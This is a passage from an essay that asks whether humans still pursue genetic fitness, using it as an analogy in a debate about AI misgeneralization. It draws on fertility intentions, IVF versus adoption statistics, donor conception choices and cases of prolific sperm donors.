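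The first of those percentages can mislead because it excludes parents. Together, the two surveys show that about 27% of childless adults under 50 expect to stay childless and say that not wanting children is a major reason. The share of all adults under 50 is smaller. But in Pew Research Center's figures on intentions, which include parents, the share of American women aged 20 to 24 who had a child or planned to have one fell from 93% in 2012 to 66% in 2023.

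Some of these women will change their minds. But the previous generation's plans hardly changed between their early twenties and early thirties, and after that they had fewer children than they had planned. If the same happens again, a third or more of these women may never become mothers. Women now in their early forties made their plans before the drop, so we can't infer from their steady average of 1.92 children that women twenty years younger will have as many.

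Genes can't have changed noticeably in eleven years, so these women's plans must have changed because the same inherited dispositions met different circumstances. That makes the wish for a child look much more dependent on surroundings than hunger is. Two thirds of the young women still want a child, which supports the case for a partial miss, but a desire that can fade this much in a decade gives little assurance that it will persist through the next.

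### Was family size always regulated?

Sotala responds to such evidence by arguing that children have always competed with other things people wanted. Drawing on a textbook, *The Anthropology of Childhood*, Sotala describes societies that kept families small without modern contraceptives. The Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed three children per family and abandoned any others in the jungle. Ayoreo women in Bolivia commonly had several brief affairs before settling into a stable relationship, and often buried the babies at birth. Two anthropologists who worked among them counted 54 infanticides in 141 births. Parents could also let a newborn die by neglecting it.

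According to Sotala, people evolved to weigh children against their other desires, and the outcome depends on their conditions. Foragers have to carry and feed children who contribute little for many years, so they want few. Farmers can put children to work early, so they want many. Sotala also discusses the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that growing wealth is returning people to the habits of foragers. On this account, modern contraception made it easier for people to limit how many children they have, which humans had always done, and their evolved motives still work.

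The infanticide evidence strongly undermines the view that people want only sex. A human baby needs years of care, so people who felt only lust would have left no descendants, even in the Stone Age. Selection must have favoured those who also wanted to keep their babies alive. The evidence doesn't establish how often foragers in general killed newborns, because a textbook's examples from three small South American societies are not a representative sample.

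But limiting a family may not affect fitness now as it did then. One study that the textbook cites links infanticide among foragers to the difficulty of carrying more than one small child from camp to camp. A mother who tried to keep two might lose both. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an Ayoreo woman with no settled partner has a baby with a 20% chance of growing up, and that raising it would prevent her from having a later baby, within a stable relationship, with a 60% chance. By giving up the first baby, she would have 0.4 more surviving children on average. Goodman and colleagues found no such gain in Sweden, where people who had fewer children had fewer descendants.

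The comparison with foragers also depends on whether one counts births or surviving children. The human population grew extremely slowly for most of prehistory, so the average woman must have had only slightly more than two children who lived to adulthood. A modern mother of two has about as many. But if half of all children died young, her ancestors had to bear more than four to raise that many, whereas she chose to stop at two even though nearly all the children she could have had would have survived.

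A reader replied to Sotala's essay that people may well have the same drives as ever, but that the argument about misgeneralization depends only on those drives now having different consequences for reproduction. Sotala accepted this and objected only to the stronger claim that human behaviour has become completely divorced from what evolution selected for. The two therefore agree about most of the facts, and the history of infanticide doesn't show how large the change has been.

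The wish for a child might be weaker than the love of one because sex produced babies whether or not anyone wanted them, so the wish probably never had to be very strong. Forager parents who decided against a baby did so after it was born, and those who kept it grew attached to it. Most modern couples decide before there is a baby to grow attached to, so the decision depends on how much they want one in the abstract. People who would do almost anything for a child of theirs can therefore put off having one for years and end up never having one.

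## Do people prefer a genetic child to an adopted one?

People who cannot conceive easily can still become parents, but nearly every way of doing so is expensive, slow or uncomfortable. Their choices are therefore good evidence of how badly they want a child and how much they care whether the child carries their genes. Their two best-known options are adoption and in vitro fertilization (IVF). In IVF, a woman takes hormones that ripen many eggs at once, a doctor collects the eggs through a needle, laboratory staff fertilize them, and the doctor places an embryo in her womb.

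If people wanted only a child to bring up, they would have little reason to go through this while other children were waiting for parents. But some people do adopt, which they would never do if they wanted only to pass on their genes.

### IVF babies and adopted children

Dyer, Chambers and colleagues (2025), in *International Committee for Monitoring Assisted Reproductive Technologies world report*, count 3,544,683 treatment cycles in 2019 and 783,073 babies. A cycle is one round of treatment, which may be collecting eggs or transferring a previously frozen embryo. Lyne (2025), in *Total IVF births soar to more than 13 million*, reports an estimate that IVF had produced between 13 and 17 million babies by 2024.

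For the United States, 2022 is the latest year with figures for IVF and for every kind of adoption.

| United States, 2022 | Children |
|---|---|
| Born from IVF | 91,771 |
| Adopted from foster care | 53,579 |
| Adopted privately within the country | 25,503 |
| Adopted from abroad | 1,516 |

The IVF figure comes from *US IVF usage increases in 2023, leads to over 95,000 babies born* (2025), a press release from the American Society for Reproductive Medicine. The adoption figures come from *Adoption by the Numbers* (Drumm, Davi and Hanlon, 2025). They exclude adoptions by stepparents and add up to 80,598. The figure for private adoptions is an estimate, because no federal agency counts them.

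So Americans adopted nearly as many children as they had through IVF, and these numbers alone give little support to the idea that they see adoption as a poor substitute. The gap has probably widened since. IVF births passed 100,000 in 2024, according to ASRM's *For the First Time, More Than 100,000 Babies Born Through IVF* (2026). That is 2.8% of the 3,628,934 American births reported in HealthDay's *Fertility rate decreased 1 percent from 2023 to 2024* (2025). Adoptions from foster care have fallen 32% from their 2019 peak, according to National Council For Adoption's *Adoption Statistics* (2026).

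Britain looks very different. The UK fertility regulator HFEA's annual statistics, *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026), report about 21,400 IVF babies for 2024. In England, 2,980 children left care through adoption in the year to March 2024, according to CoramBAAF. England has about 84% of the UK's population, so if the adoption rate is similar elsewhere in the UK, there are about six IVF babies for every child adopted from care.

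The British probably don't care so much more about genes than Americans do. The American count includes grandparents and other relatives who adopt a child they already know. In England, relatives often become special guardians instead, which gives them parental responsibility without an adoption. The Department for Education's *Children looked after in England including adoptions* (2026) records 3,870 new special guardianships in the year to March 2026, 90% of them to relatives or friends, and 2,720 adoptions.

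The number of adoptions depends on what courts and agencies allow as well as on what would-be parents want. Adoptions from care in England rose from 3,090 in 2011 to 5,360 in 2015, then fell to 2,890 by 2021, after two rulings in 2013 that judges should order adoption only when nothing else would do. The wish to adopt is unlikely to have risen and fallen that fast.

### Is there a shortage of children?

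The clearest case of a shortage is adoption from abroad. Drumm and colleagues report that Americans adopted 22,989 foreign children in 2004 and 1,274 in 2023. The U.S. State Department lists several reasons other countries have slowed or stopped such adoptions, including better social services, political events and changing attitudes to adoption at home. China announced in 2024 that it was ending its programme. Americans may well want to adopt from abroad as much as they ever did.

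Within rich countries, though, many children are waiting to be adopted. The National Council For Adoption counts 67,249 such children in American foster care at the end of 2025, though some were not yet legally free to be adopted. Another 15,030 young people grew too old for foster care that year and left without a permanent family.

The English figures are more useful, because they cover waiting families as well as waiting children. Coram's *Adoption and Special Guardianship Quarterly Data Collection* (2026) reports that 3,010 children with a court's permission for adoption had no placement in March 2026, while 1,400 approved families were waiting for a child. Of those children, 1,800 were "harder to place" because they were five or older, had a disability, belonged to a group of siblings, or came from an ethnic minority. That leaves 1,210 other children for 1,400 families. So although England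 has too few adopters for the harder-to-place children, it also has too few of the children whom adopters most readily accept.

Couples may choose IVF over adoption simply because they want a baby. Even the children who are easiest to place are hardly ever newborns. The Department for Education gives an average age at adoption of three years. Children wait an average of 27 months between entering care and being legally adopted, and most of them entered care because of abuse or neglect.

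Counting people when they first apply is another way to allow for screening and matching. Coram reports that 3,180 families registered to adopt in England in the year to March 2026, the fifth annual fall in a row, and that agencies approved 2,240. HFEA counts about 53,000 IVF patients in the UK in 2024. Even after adjusting for the other three nations, there are more than ten IVF patients for every family that registers to adopt. Agencies haven't yet turned anyone away at registration, so refusals can't explain the difference, although fear of refusal or a long wait might deter some people from applying.

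Many more people consider adoption than go through with it. In the 2002 US National Survey of Family Growth, about a third of women aged 18 to 44 had considered adopting at some time, and about 1% had done it. Some would have adopted later, and considering adoption requires no commitment. But people also consider IVF without needing it, and the comparison with IVF patients suggests that many would-be parents try to have a genetic child first and turn to adoption only if that fails.

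### What people pay

A cycle of IVF in the United States costs $15,000 to $20,000, and patients need an average of 2.5 cycles before a viable pregnancy, according to government figures in USAFacts' *How many IVF babies are born in the US?*. At those rates, a pregnancy through IVF typically costs $37,500 to $50,000, and private insurance often doesn't cover the treatment. Adopting a baby privately can cost about as much. Adopting from foster care usually costs the parents very little.

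The cost of a birth through IVF rises steeply with the woman's age. Contemporary OB/GYN (2024) gives the share of planned egg collections at American clinics in 2022 that led to a live birth. Dividing the lower price of a cycle by that share gives a rough cost per birth.

| Woman's age | Collections leading to a live birth | Collections per birth | Cost per birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 43.1% | 2.3 | $35,000 |
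| 35–37 | 31% | 3.2 | $48,000 |
| 38–40 | 19% | 5.3 | $79,000 |
| Over 42 | 3.2% | 31 | $469,000 |

The last row describes a group, since no woman goes through 31 collections. Together, 31 women over 42 would spend nearly half a million dollars for one baby, and the other 30 would not have a baby from the treatment. That is a lot to pay for a small chance of a child, though some of the women may have overestimated their odds. Georgina Chambers, who led the worldwide estimate, tells Lyne that people commonly believe IVF can readily solve infertility and delay having children as a result.

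Younger patients also need persistence. *Psychological aspects of infertility* assumes a 20% chance of a birth from each attempt. At that rate, about half of couples (0.8³) would still have no baby after three attempts, and about a third (0.8⁵) after five. The real shares are probably higher, since the couples who remain after several failures tend to be those with the worst chances.

The treatment carries some physical risk. *More than 1.15 million fertility treatment cycles reported across Europe* (2026), a release from the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology, lists 1,760 cases of ovarian hyperstimulation (a dangerous over-reaction to the hormones), 965 of bleeding, 218 of infection and four deaths in 2023, and warns that clinics probably under-report them. Patients seem to accept this risk fairly readily. In *Driving factors in treatment decision-making of patients seeking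 medical assistance for infertility*, a review of studies that asked people to choose between hypothetical treatments, physical burden had little influence on their choices. Psychological strain more often drove people to give up. The same studies found that patients never put the chance of pregnancy above the health of the child, which makes sense if they wanted a child to love and not just a birth.

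### What happens when somebody else pays

If IVF patients want a child as much as their spending suggests, many people who can't afford treatment presumably want one just as much. They should seek treatment when the price drops.

A study of 22 countries and regions, described in PR Newswire's *Halving fertility treatment costs could more than double births* (2026), found a very strong relationship between the affordability of fertility treatment and the share of births it accounts for. The researchers divided what a household would have to pay for one live birth, after subsidies, by the median household income, and got 13% in Israel and 825% in most of Africa. Treatment accounted for 11.8% of births in South Korea, 11.7% in Spain and 9.3% in Japan, but only 0.2% to 0.4% in places such as India and Brazil, where a baby costs two or three years' income. Halving the cost was associated with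 2.67 times as many births from treatment.

If that relationship were causal, halving the price would lead patients to spend about a third more in total (2.67 × 0.5 ≈ 1.33). It probably isn't wholly causal, because countries with generous subsidies also tend to have more clinics and older mothers. The lead author also works for a fertility technology company.

Japan expanded insurance cover for fertility treatment in 2022. *Assisted reproductive technology in Japan*, the national summary for that year, reports 9.1% more cycles and 10.6% more babies than in 2021, and the 2023 summary reports further increases of 3.3% and 10.2%. These increases are far smaller than the international comparison would suggest, but Japan had already subsidized treatment, so for many couples the price can't have fallen by half.

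Patients in the UK have also kept paying for IVF as public funding has become scarcer. According to the HFEA, the National Health Service funded 35% of IVF cycles in 2019 and 28% in 2024, while the number of patients continued to rise. In 2024, it funded 54% of cycles in Scotland and 25% in England.

South Korea's figure is the most surprising, since the country's fertility rate is so low. The figure is high partly because South Koreans have so few children overall. If they had enough to replace themselves, the same number of IVF babies would make up less than 5% of births. Late motherhood also contributes, because it makes treatment necessary more often. But the figure is still some evidence against the total-divergence claim, because South Koreans are often cited as an example of people losing interest in reproduction, yet they make unusually heavy use of IVF, which is an unpleasant way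 to reproduce.

However, these patients usually want a child rather than a large family. Chambers says that IVF is very good at resolving childlessness but does little to raise the number of children a woman has. Going from no children to one still greatly increases a person's fitness.

### Genes, pregnancy or a newborn?

People can prefer IVF to adoption for reasons other than wanting a genetic child. IVF also provides a pregnancy and a newborn, and it spares the parents an assessment by a social worker. Friends and relatives readily treat the child as the couple's own. Finding out how much the genes matter requires studying people who can have most of these things without a genetic link to the child.

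| Route for a man and a woman | Her genes | His genes | Pregnancy | Newborn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVF with their own egg and sperm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Donor sperm | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Donor egg | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Donor embryo | no | no | yes | yes |
| Surrogacy with their own egg and sperm | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Adoption | no | no | no | rarely |

The most informative comparison is between the first two rows. If only the man has a fertility problem, a clinic can put a donor's sperm into the woman's womb. This procedure, donor insemination, is much cheaper and much less invasive than IVF. The couple still get a pregnancy, a newborn, and a child whom everybody will assume is theirs, and they give up only the man's genetic link to the child.

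Alternatively, a technician can inject one of the man's own sperm into an egg, which works even when he has very few. This is called intracytoplasmic sperm injection (ICSI), and the woman must take hormones and have her eggs collected, as in any IVF. She would be the genetic mother either way, so she does this so that the child will have his genes too.

Couples overwhelmingly choose to use the man's own sperm rather than a donor's. According to the HFEA, 2,660 patients had donor insemination in 2024. Single women made up 51% of them and women in female couples 42%, which leaves fewer than 200 women with a male partner. About 47,000 patients with a male partner had IVF, with or without ICSI. According to ESHRE's *ART fact sheet* (2025), only the man has a physical problem in 20% to 30% of infertile couples. If that holds for British patients, roughly ten thousand of the 47,000 may have had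 IVF because of their partner's sperm.

Some heterosexual couples might combine IVF with donor sperm, but probably not many. IVF with the patient's own eggs and donor sperm produced 13% of British IVF births. Single women and female couples made up about 12% of IVF patients and had slightly higher success rates than other patients, so they could account for nearly all of those births.

This is strong evidence that something about the man's genetic link matters to couples, and a wish for pregnancy or a newborn can't explain it. But couples may not want the man's genes as such. Some men dislike the thought of another man's sperm, worry that the child won't look like them, or fear what people would say if they found out. Couples may also choose IVF because it has a higher success rate per cycle than insemination. Still, a man's insistence that the child be "his", like a king's wish for an heir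 of his own blood, is very close to a wish for genetic fitness.

### Genes without pregnancy

Men who become fathers through a surrogate, a woman who carries the child for them, have a genetic link to the child but don't go through pregnancy. *Single fathers' experiences of using egg donation and surrogacy* reports that many of the men interviewed valued this link. Some gave a practical reason, preferring a surrogate who carried another woman's egg so that she would have no genetic claim to the baby. One father said, "you're just growing my baby rather than giving me yours". Genes seem to have mattered to him partly because they settled whose child it was. Men who didn't care about genes may have adopted instead, which would have kept them out of the study.

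A male couple can't both be the genetic father of one child. *Gay fathers' motivations for and feelings about surrogacy* reports on 35 genetic fathers, 32 non-genetic fathers and five who didn't know which they were. At least 32 men had therefore taken part in an expensive process to raise a child they hadn't genetically fathered. But the ways some couples decided who would be the genetic father suggest that genes mattered to them. Some took turns. In other couples, one man provided the sperm and a sister provided the egg. If she was the other man's sister, the child was genetically his niece or nephew, with a relatedness of one quarter. By Hamilton's measure, this is close to the best a couple can do without having a second child with the other man's sperm.

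Female couples can also divide parenthood through what HFEA calls reciprocal IVF, in which one woman is the genetic mother and the other gives birth. A clinic collects eggs from the first woman, fertilizes them with donor sperm, and transfers an embryo to her partner. The number of female same-sex IVF patients in the UK rose from about 1,000 in 2014 to 2,800 in 2024, and HFEA attributes the growing use of IVF among these couples partly to this method.

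Reciprocal IVF is hard to explain if each woman cares only about passing on her genes. The woman who gives birth carries a child from her partner's egg, which adds nothing to her own genetic fitness, although in many cases she could have used her own egg and had a much simpler treatment. If both women cared mainly about genes, choosing whose egg to use ought to be painful. Yet in the survey of 217 women reported in *Female couples undergoing assisted reproduction*, more than three quarters said that choosing the treatment and the roles had been easy or very easy, and couples who used reciprocal IVF answered much as others did. Some couples may plan to swap roles for a second child, and some may choose the younger woman's eggs for medical reasons. But many of these women seem to regard giving birth and passing on genes as two good ways to be a mother.

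When people don't have to choose, many say that a genetic tie to their children is unimportant to them. In *Fertility preservation decision making amongst Australian transgender and non-binary adults*, 66% of the 244 people who answered the question said this. That probably overstates how many would-be parents are indifferent, since only a third of the childless participants wanted children. Among participants who had frozen eggs or sperm, which people often do before medical treatment that could make them infertile, 71% thought genetic relatedness important, compared with 31% of the rest. Some of them may have come to care more about it after freezing their eggs or sperm.

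### Accepting a donor's egg

Donor eggs are the most important evidence against a strong preference for one's own genes. A woman who uses a donor egg goes through pregnancy and birth and raises a child who inherits none of her genes. The practice is not rare. *Psychological aspects of infertility* reports that some 82,000 of the roughly 1.08 million cycles carried out by clinics in Europe in 2019 used donor eggs.

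Most of these women have little choice if they want to give birth. Eggs age quickly, and HFEA reports that an embryo from a patient's own egg leads to a birth 38% of the time if she is under 35 but 8% if she is 43 or 44. Donors are usually young, and Dyer and colleagues give a worldwide delivery rate of 34.6% per transfer with donor eggs. At these rates, a woman of 43 who has three transfers has about a 22% chance of a baby with her own eggs and about 72% with a donor's.

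A woman choosing between her own eggs and a donor's would use the donor's from the start if she cared only about having a baby (and could afford them and the law allowed it), and would never use them if she cared only about her genes. Many patients care about both. *A conceptual framework for patient-centered fertility treatment*, which draws on interviews with couples, adds genetic parentage to its list of what patients weigh because it was an important consideration for most couples, including some who never raised it. One couple refused any treatment that involved a third person's genes. Others wanted to try with their own eggs and sperm first, and would consider a donor if that failed and a donor would improve their chances.

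For people like this, the preference for a genetic child is real but limited. One could measure it by how many failed attempts they accept before they switch. A woman of 43 who tries three transfers with her own eggs before turning to a donor has accepted a 78% chance that all three will fail, along with the cost and the delay. No registry seems to publish how many women do this. Japan's registry recorded 205,986 cycles in women of 40 or over in 2023, but Japanese clinics offer very little egg donation, so these women's persistence with their own eggs isn't evidence that they would refuse a donor's.

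Using donor eggs also allows the male partner to be the genetic father. In the UK, 5% of IVF births came from donor eggs and the partner's sperm, and only 1% from donor embryos or from donor eggs and donor sperm together. This difference is weaker evidence that couples value his genetic link than it looks, because a healthy partner's sperm is free and a couple would use it even if they cared very little about his genes.

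People who give up both genetic links to a child don't seem to do so because they think genes matter less. *Acceptance and Disclosure* compares 145 people who had used donor eggs with 58 who had used donor embryos and so had no genetic link on either side. The two groups gave almost the same answers about how far genes explain illness, personality and intelligence. They differed a little over whether the children should know about their origins: 19% of the egg recipients and 7% of the embryo recipients strongly agreed that this was important to them. The comparison leaves out people who turned donation down, whose beliefs might be quite different.

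Parents who have a child with donated eggs or sperm can still grieve the loss of their own fertility, which a donor can't restore. *Infertility grief and filiation experiences 25 years later*, a study of such parents, treats this grief as separate from grief over the child a couple had hoped for.

A technique now in development may eventually make it possible to measure the preference much better. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University made human eggs that carried the DNA of skin cells, and fertilized them. The embryos had abnormal chromosomes, and the method isn't yet safe to use. If it ever works, a woman of 45 will be able to choose between a donor's egg and one with her own genes, and she will go through pregnancy and have a newborn either way. ICSI has already given infertile men a similar choice, and hardly any of these couples in Britain now choose a donor. Women might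 choose differently, since pregnancy gives them a bond with the child that a man with a donor-conceived child doesn't have, but most would very likely still prefer an egg with their own genes.

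## What do prolific sperm donors show?

Couples who choose IVF over a donor's sperm want to raise a child who carries the man's genes. A sperm donor, by contrast, can have many genetic children with almost no expense or effort while other people carry, feed and educate them, but he usually won't raise any of them himself. Few opportunities would better suit a man whose explicit aim was to spread his genes, so how men respond to this one tests quite directly whether they have that aim.

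### Men with a hundred children or more

The best-documented case is Jonathan Meijer, a Dutchman who had at least 550 children in the Netherlands and abroad, according to Al Jazeera's *Sperm donor who fathered at least 550 kids banned by Dutch court*. Dutch guidelines limit a donor to 25 children with 12 mothers. In April 2023, a court in The Hague ordered Meijer to stop donating sperm to new prospective parents.

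The figure of 550 comes from Meijer himself. According to Stichting Donorkind's *Dagvaarding in kort geding* (2023), the writ that began the case, he gave his total as 250 in February 2021, 350 that June and 550 more recently. The foundation suspected that even 550 was too low. It calculated that Cryos, a Danish sperm bank, could have produced about 450 children from some 200 donations, assuming 15 straws of sperm per donation and a 15% chance of success per straw. This is close to an upper limit because it assumes that women used every straw. Meijer's own guess for Cryos was 40 to 50 children. By 2017, an official analysis had found at least 102 children conceived through Dutch clinics alone.

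Meijer put considerable effort into donating. He donated at 11 Dutch clinics and told any that asked that he wasn't donating elsewhere. He was also registered at Cryos under a false name, and travelled to Copenhagen for about four days every month. He advertised on at least eight websites as well. Women who found him online paid for his travel and a test for sexually transmitted infections, and they usually inseminated themselves rather than having sex with him.

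Robert Albon, an American in Britain who calls himself Joe Donor, says he has fathered more than 180 children in about 12 years. In the High Court judgment *Re N*, McFarlane (2026) calls this claim "uncorroborated". An earlier judge, whose 2025 ruling Suess quotes at length in *Joe and the Juice*, had detailed evidence about only six women in England and Wales who had carried Albon's children. Albon told the court he kept in touch with more than 60 of his children, but he could name no more than ten. His real total may be well below 180.

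Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram, has six children with three partners. A clinic told him that his sperm donations over 15 years had produced more than 100 others in 12 countries (Burleigh 2025, *Billionaire Telegram founder leaves his $14 billion fortune to the 100+ children*).

Some fertility doctors have had large numbers of children by deceiving their patients. Donald Cline, a doctor in Indiana, secretly used his own sperm to inseminate dozens of women. Al Jazeera mentions two Dutch doctors, one with at least 49 children and the other with at least 17.

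### What the men wanted

Meijer comes closest to giving up a good deal to spread his genes without getting any of the ordinary rewards. He usually had no sex with the women, seems to have made little money from his private donations, and said he kept track of every birth.

He told a Dutch newspaper that he wanted to do something for other people and liked the thought of the children and parents eventually being in touch, like one large family. He also agreed that the urge to reproduce played a part, and said he thought all donors liked the idea of having more offspring. He said he would think about stopping only if he found a partner. But according to Stichting Donorkind, he had a partner from the summer of 2020 until September 2022, and in December 2021 he was still donating and had no plans to stop.

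This looks very much like a desire for many descendants, which is about as close to genetic fitness as a proximate desire can get. But the same writ mentions a competition among mass donors to father the most children. A man who enjoys that contest may care more about winning than about the children, and in other circumstances he might have competed at something else.

Albon's motives are less clear. He told the court that he had wanted more children but his wife had not, that he had then had two with another woman, and that donating let him have more "without complications". The judge, Mr Justice Poole, wondered whether Albon wanted sex with many women, felt compelled to reproduce, enjoyed knowing that he had scores of children, craved attention or hoped to secure his immigration status. Poole found it difficult to say, because Albon reflects little on himself.

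Albon certainly gets ordinary rewards such as sex and money from donating. By his own account, just over half of the women who use his service have intercourse with him. He charges £100 to post a sample that costs him about £50 to send, and in 2024 he had about £800 a month left after expenses. Poole concluded that Albon was running a business. That is a low income for someone who speaks Japanese and Chinese and has worked as a translator, so money probably doesn't fully explain why he donates, although his immigration status may have limited his other job options.

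Both Albon and another British donor, James MacDougall, went to court to seek a role in some of their children's lives. MacDougall had fathered 15 children and, according to New Law Journal, had deliberately hidden from the parents that he had Fragile X syndrome, an inherited condition. Donors who seek contact seem to want more than to pass on their genes, though in an earlier case a judge found that Albon had applied mainly to help his immigration claim.

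Durov's explanation is more conventional. TheCable reports that he first donated because a friend was infertile, and continued because a clinic told him it was badly short of good donors. Dhanam's *Telegram founder Durov to leave wealth to over 100 children* reports that a doctor told him donating was his "civic duty".

Durov's will is more revealing, because it divides his fortune equally among all his children, including those from his donations, at about $132 million each. Well over 90% of the money would go to people he has not raised and in most cases has probably never met. He seems to regard a genetic link as enough to make someone his child.

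But if he wanted as many descendants as possible, he would be spending the money very badly. If a surrogate birth costs $200,000, including the donor egg, his $13.9 billion would pay for almost 70,000 more children. He is instead using it to make about a hundred children extremely rich, and rich people have, at best, slightly more children than others.

The doctors are in some ways the purest cases, because they got no sex and no child to bring up, and they risked their careers. However, convenience could explain at least some of what they did. If a patient was at the right point in her cycle and no donor was in the building, a doctor could use his own sperm to avoid cancelling the appointment. The doctors also did much less than they could have. Participants in the online debate about AI and evolution have pointed out that they were well paid, yet none seems to have spent his savings on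 surrogates or persuaded other doctors to use his sperm.

### When the clinic decides

A man can also have a very large number of donor children without trying to. *Ethical sperm donation* quotes a 2011 report about an American group of 150 half-siblings from one donor. He may have visited a single sperm bank for a while as a student and forgotten about it. The bank decided how many families would use his sperm.

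The Dutch law article *Regulering in Nederland van massadonatie in internationale context* cites a June 2025 news report that a popular clinic in the Netherlands had also knowingly created mass donors for years. Such donors have high realised fitness, but the number of children they fathered is almost no evidence of what they wanted.

Some ordinary donors dislike the idea of having so many children. The 2011 report describes American donors as increasingly concerned about the numbers, and quotes one who asked how many children might result and learned that nobody knew. A man trying to spread his genes would have hoped for a very high number.

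Clinics pay sperm donors, which is also evidence against the theory that men are eager to spread their genes. If many men wanted genetic children they would never meet, clinics could charge them to donate. Instead, British clinics pay donors up to £45 a visit, and Durov's clinic appealed to his sense of duty because it was short of suitable men.

### How much does a man give up by not donating?

One participant in the online debate estimated that men who don't donate sperm give up a fitness gain of more than 10,000%, and put the number of serial donors in the hundreds, among billions of people. For a father of two, a 10,000% gain would mean 200 more children. Meijer shows that this is possible, but most men could expect far fewer.

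Many countries limit how many children one donor can father through their clinics, or how many families can use his sperm. The table uses the limits that BioEdge gives and assumes that each British family has two children by the donor.

| | Donor children | Gain for a father of two |
|---|---|---|
| German limit (15 children) | 15 | 750% |
| British limit (10 families) | 20 | 1,000% |
| Dutch guideline (25 children) | 25 | 1,250% |
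| As many as Durov's clinic reported | more than 100 | more than 5,000% |
| As many as Meijer | at least 550 | at least 27,500% |

A man who donated up to the British limit would have 22 children in all, eleven times as many as a father of two. That is an enormous difference by biological standards, but it is only a tenth of the forum estimate.

The limits are also easy to get around. Each applies to only one country, so a donor who had 20 children in each of 12 countries would have 240, a gain of 12,000%. The United States has no legal limit, only a professional guideline of 25 children per donor in a population of 800,000. If applied separately to each 800,000 of the country's roughly 340 million people, the guideline would allow one man more than 10,000 children. DW explains that Meijer could go from clinic to clinic because the Netherlands had no central register of donors.

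Screening matters more for an ordinary man. Clinics turn away applicants whose sperm freezes badly or who might pass on a disease. If a clinic accepted one applicant in twenty, and every donor it accepted reached the British limit, applicants would average one extra child each (0.05 × 20), a gain of 50% for a father of two.

The largest correction is for demand. In 2011, estimates of the number of American children born each year from donor sperm ranged from 30,000 to 60,000. About two million American men reach adulthood each year. If all of them tried to donate, they would average at most 0.03 donor children each, because too few women want donor sperm. A few men can have huge numbers of donor children only because nearly all the others aren't interested in donating.

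These figures also allow a rough estimate of how many men become donors. If the average American donor had ten children, 3,000 to 6,000 new donors a year would supply all the births, or between one man in 670 and one in 330. If the average donor had only three, the share would still be no more than about 1%. More men must apply, since clinics reject many applicants. Serial donors are much rarer. Stichting Donorkind cites a report of three mass donors besides Meijer in the Netherlands, which has several million adult men.

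So the forum estimate greatly exaggerates what a typical man loses, but its author's point about motives doesn't depend on the estimate being right. An expected gain of one child from a few afternoons at a clinic is far more than a man could add to his genetic fitness in any other way with the same time and effort. If a clinic rejected him, he could advertise online, as Meijer and Albon did. A man trying to maximize his fitness would at least apply, but hardly any men do.

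Some men may decide against donating sperm because they don't want a child they have never met to contact them twenty years later. Under a Dutch law in force since 2004, donor-conceived children can learn their donor's identity from the age of sixteen. This concern is reasonable, but it would matter little to a man who cared mainly about passing on his genes, since the child would already exist by then.

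### Do the donors count as pursuing fitness?

Jacob Cannell, who argues that evolution largely succeeded in aligning humans with genetic fitness, uses such donors as evidence. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a written dialogue with a pseudonymous writer called TekhneMakre, he says that some individuals are definitely optimizing strongly for fitness. Cannell points to men who go to great lengths to donate sperm for trivial pay or none, and to others who commit felonies that carry long prison sentences in order to do it. (Cline, at least, never went to prison. He pleaded guilty to obstructing justice and received a suspended sentence.)

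TekhneMakre accepts most of these examples, saying that the "super sperm donors" and Cline probably count, as do women who freely choose to have a dozen children, and perhaps Genghis Khan. But TekhneMakre objects that such people are very rare. Men are rarely keen to donate sperm, and many couples who could easily raise a child take care not to conceive one. TekhneMakre is also revolted by the idea of a humanity made up entirely of copies of TekhneMakre, which would be a strange reaction in someone who wanted to spread their genes as widely as possible.

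The two disagree more sharply about Elon Musk, who has had many children. Cannell says Musk is on course for very high fitness without consciously aiming at it, and takes this as typical of how the brain works. Like Symons, Cannell thinks no workable brain could aim at fitness directly. Cannell's reason is that a brain running on about 20 watts cannot calculate the effect of every action on its genes.

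TekhneMakre replies that Musk is "obviously not optimizing hard" for offspring, and asks how many sperm donations he could make if he tried. Durov's case suggests that such donations could produce a very large number of children. In July 2026 a Moscow clinic was still enrolling women for IVF with Durov's sperm, according to АГН «Москва»'s *Программа ЭКО с биоматериалом Павла Дурова продолжает действовать в Москве*. Clinics would probably have little trouble finding women who wanted Musk's.

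Cannell's point about computing power is a good explanation for why people don't calculate the fitness value of every meal. It doesn't explain men's lack of interest in donating sperm, because the reasoning is so easy. A man needs to know only that clinics use donated sperm to make babies and that the babies will carry his genes. Most men know both and still have no desire to donate, and more computing power wouldn't give them one.

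On the other hand, people can want something without maximizing it. People who want to be rich still take holidays and turn down well-paid jobs they would hate. TekhneMakre allows that Musk, like the kings who had enormous families, is evidence that something in humans keeps track of the number of their offspring, which is a real concession to the partial miss. That evidence is compatible with a desire that responds to children a man knows about and can call his own, but not to the 200 he could have through a clinic.

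Cannell also replies that evolution never needed every individual to succeed, and that the species should be judged as a whole. Making that argument, sound or not, means giving up the claim that the donors were supposed to support. If a handful of men in each country want as many genetic children as possible, they show that a human brain can aim at something very like genetic fitness, but also that this aim is unusual.

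### Are sperm banks too new?

A defender of the partial miss can say that we should expect men to be indifferent to sperm banks even if their evolved desires are working perfectly. Sperm banks have existed for only a few decades, so selection has had no time to produce a desire to visit one, just as it has had no time to produce a fear of electric sockets.

This is a good defence of those desires, but anyone who makes it concedes that men have no explicit aim of spreading their genes. An explicit aim doesn't have to evolve separately for each new opportunity. Someone who wants money will open an online brokerage account, although his ancestors never saw one, because he can work out that it will help him get money. Men could work out the same thing about sperm banks if they wanted to spread their genes.

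Newness can't be the whole explanation, because IVF is about as new and people pay tens of thousands of dollars for it. IVF can give them a baby to raise, which they already wanted. A man who donates to a sperm bank may never see the children he fathers, and few men seem to have wanted such children for their own sake.

Men have presumably also fathered children whom other people raised, through affairs, for as long as there have been couples. But men evolved to want the sex, and a clinic lets them father children without it.

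## Do people care about genes, or about what usually goes with them?

Hardly any men want genetic children they will never meet, but couples go to great trouble to make sure the child they raise carries the man's genes. To explain both facts, we need to know what people respond to when they treat someone as their own child, brother or niece.

Our ancestors couldn't observe genes, so they could favour their relatives only by responding to signs that usually went with shared genes, such as growing up in the same household. Selection could have made people care about the genetic tie itself and treat the signs as evidence of it, or it could have made them simply become attached to anyone who shows the signs. These attitudes lead to the same behaviour until people learn that the signs have misled them. Those who care about the tie should then feel differently, while those who respond only to the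 signs should carry on as before.

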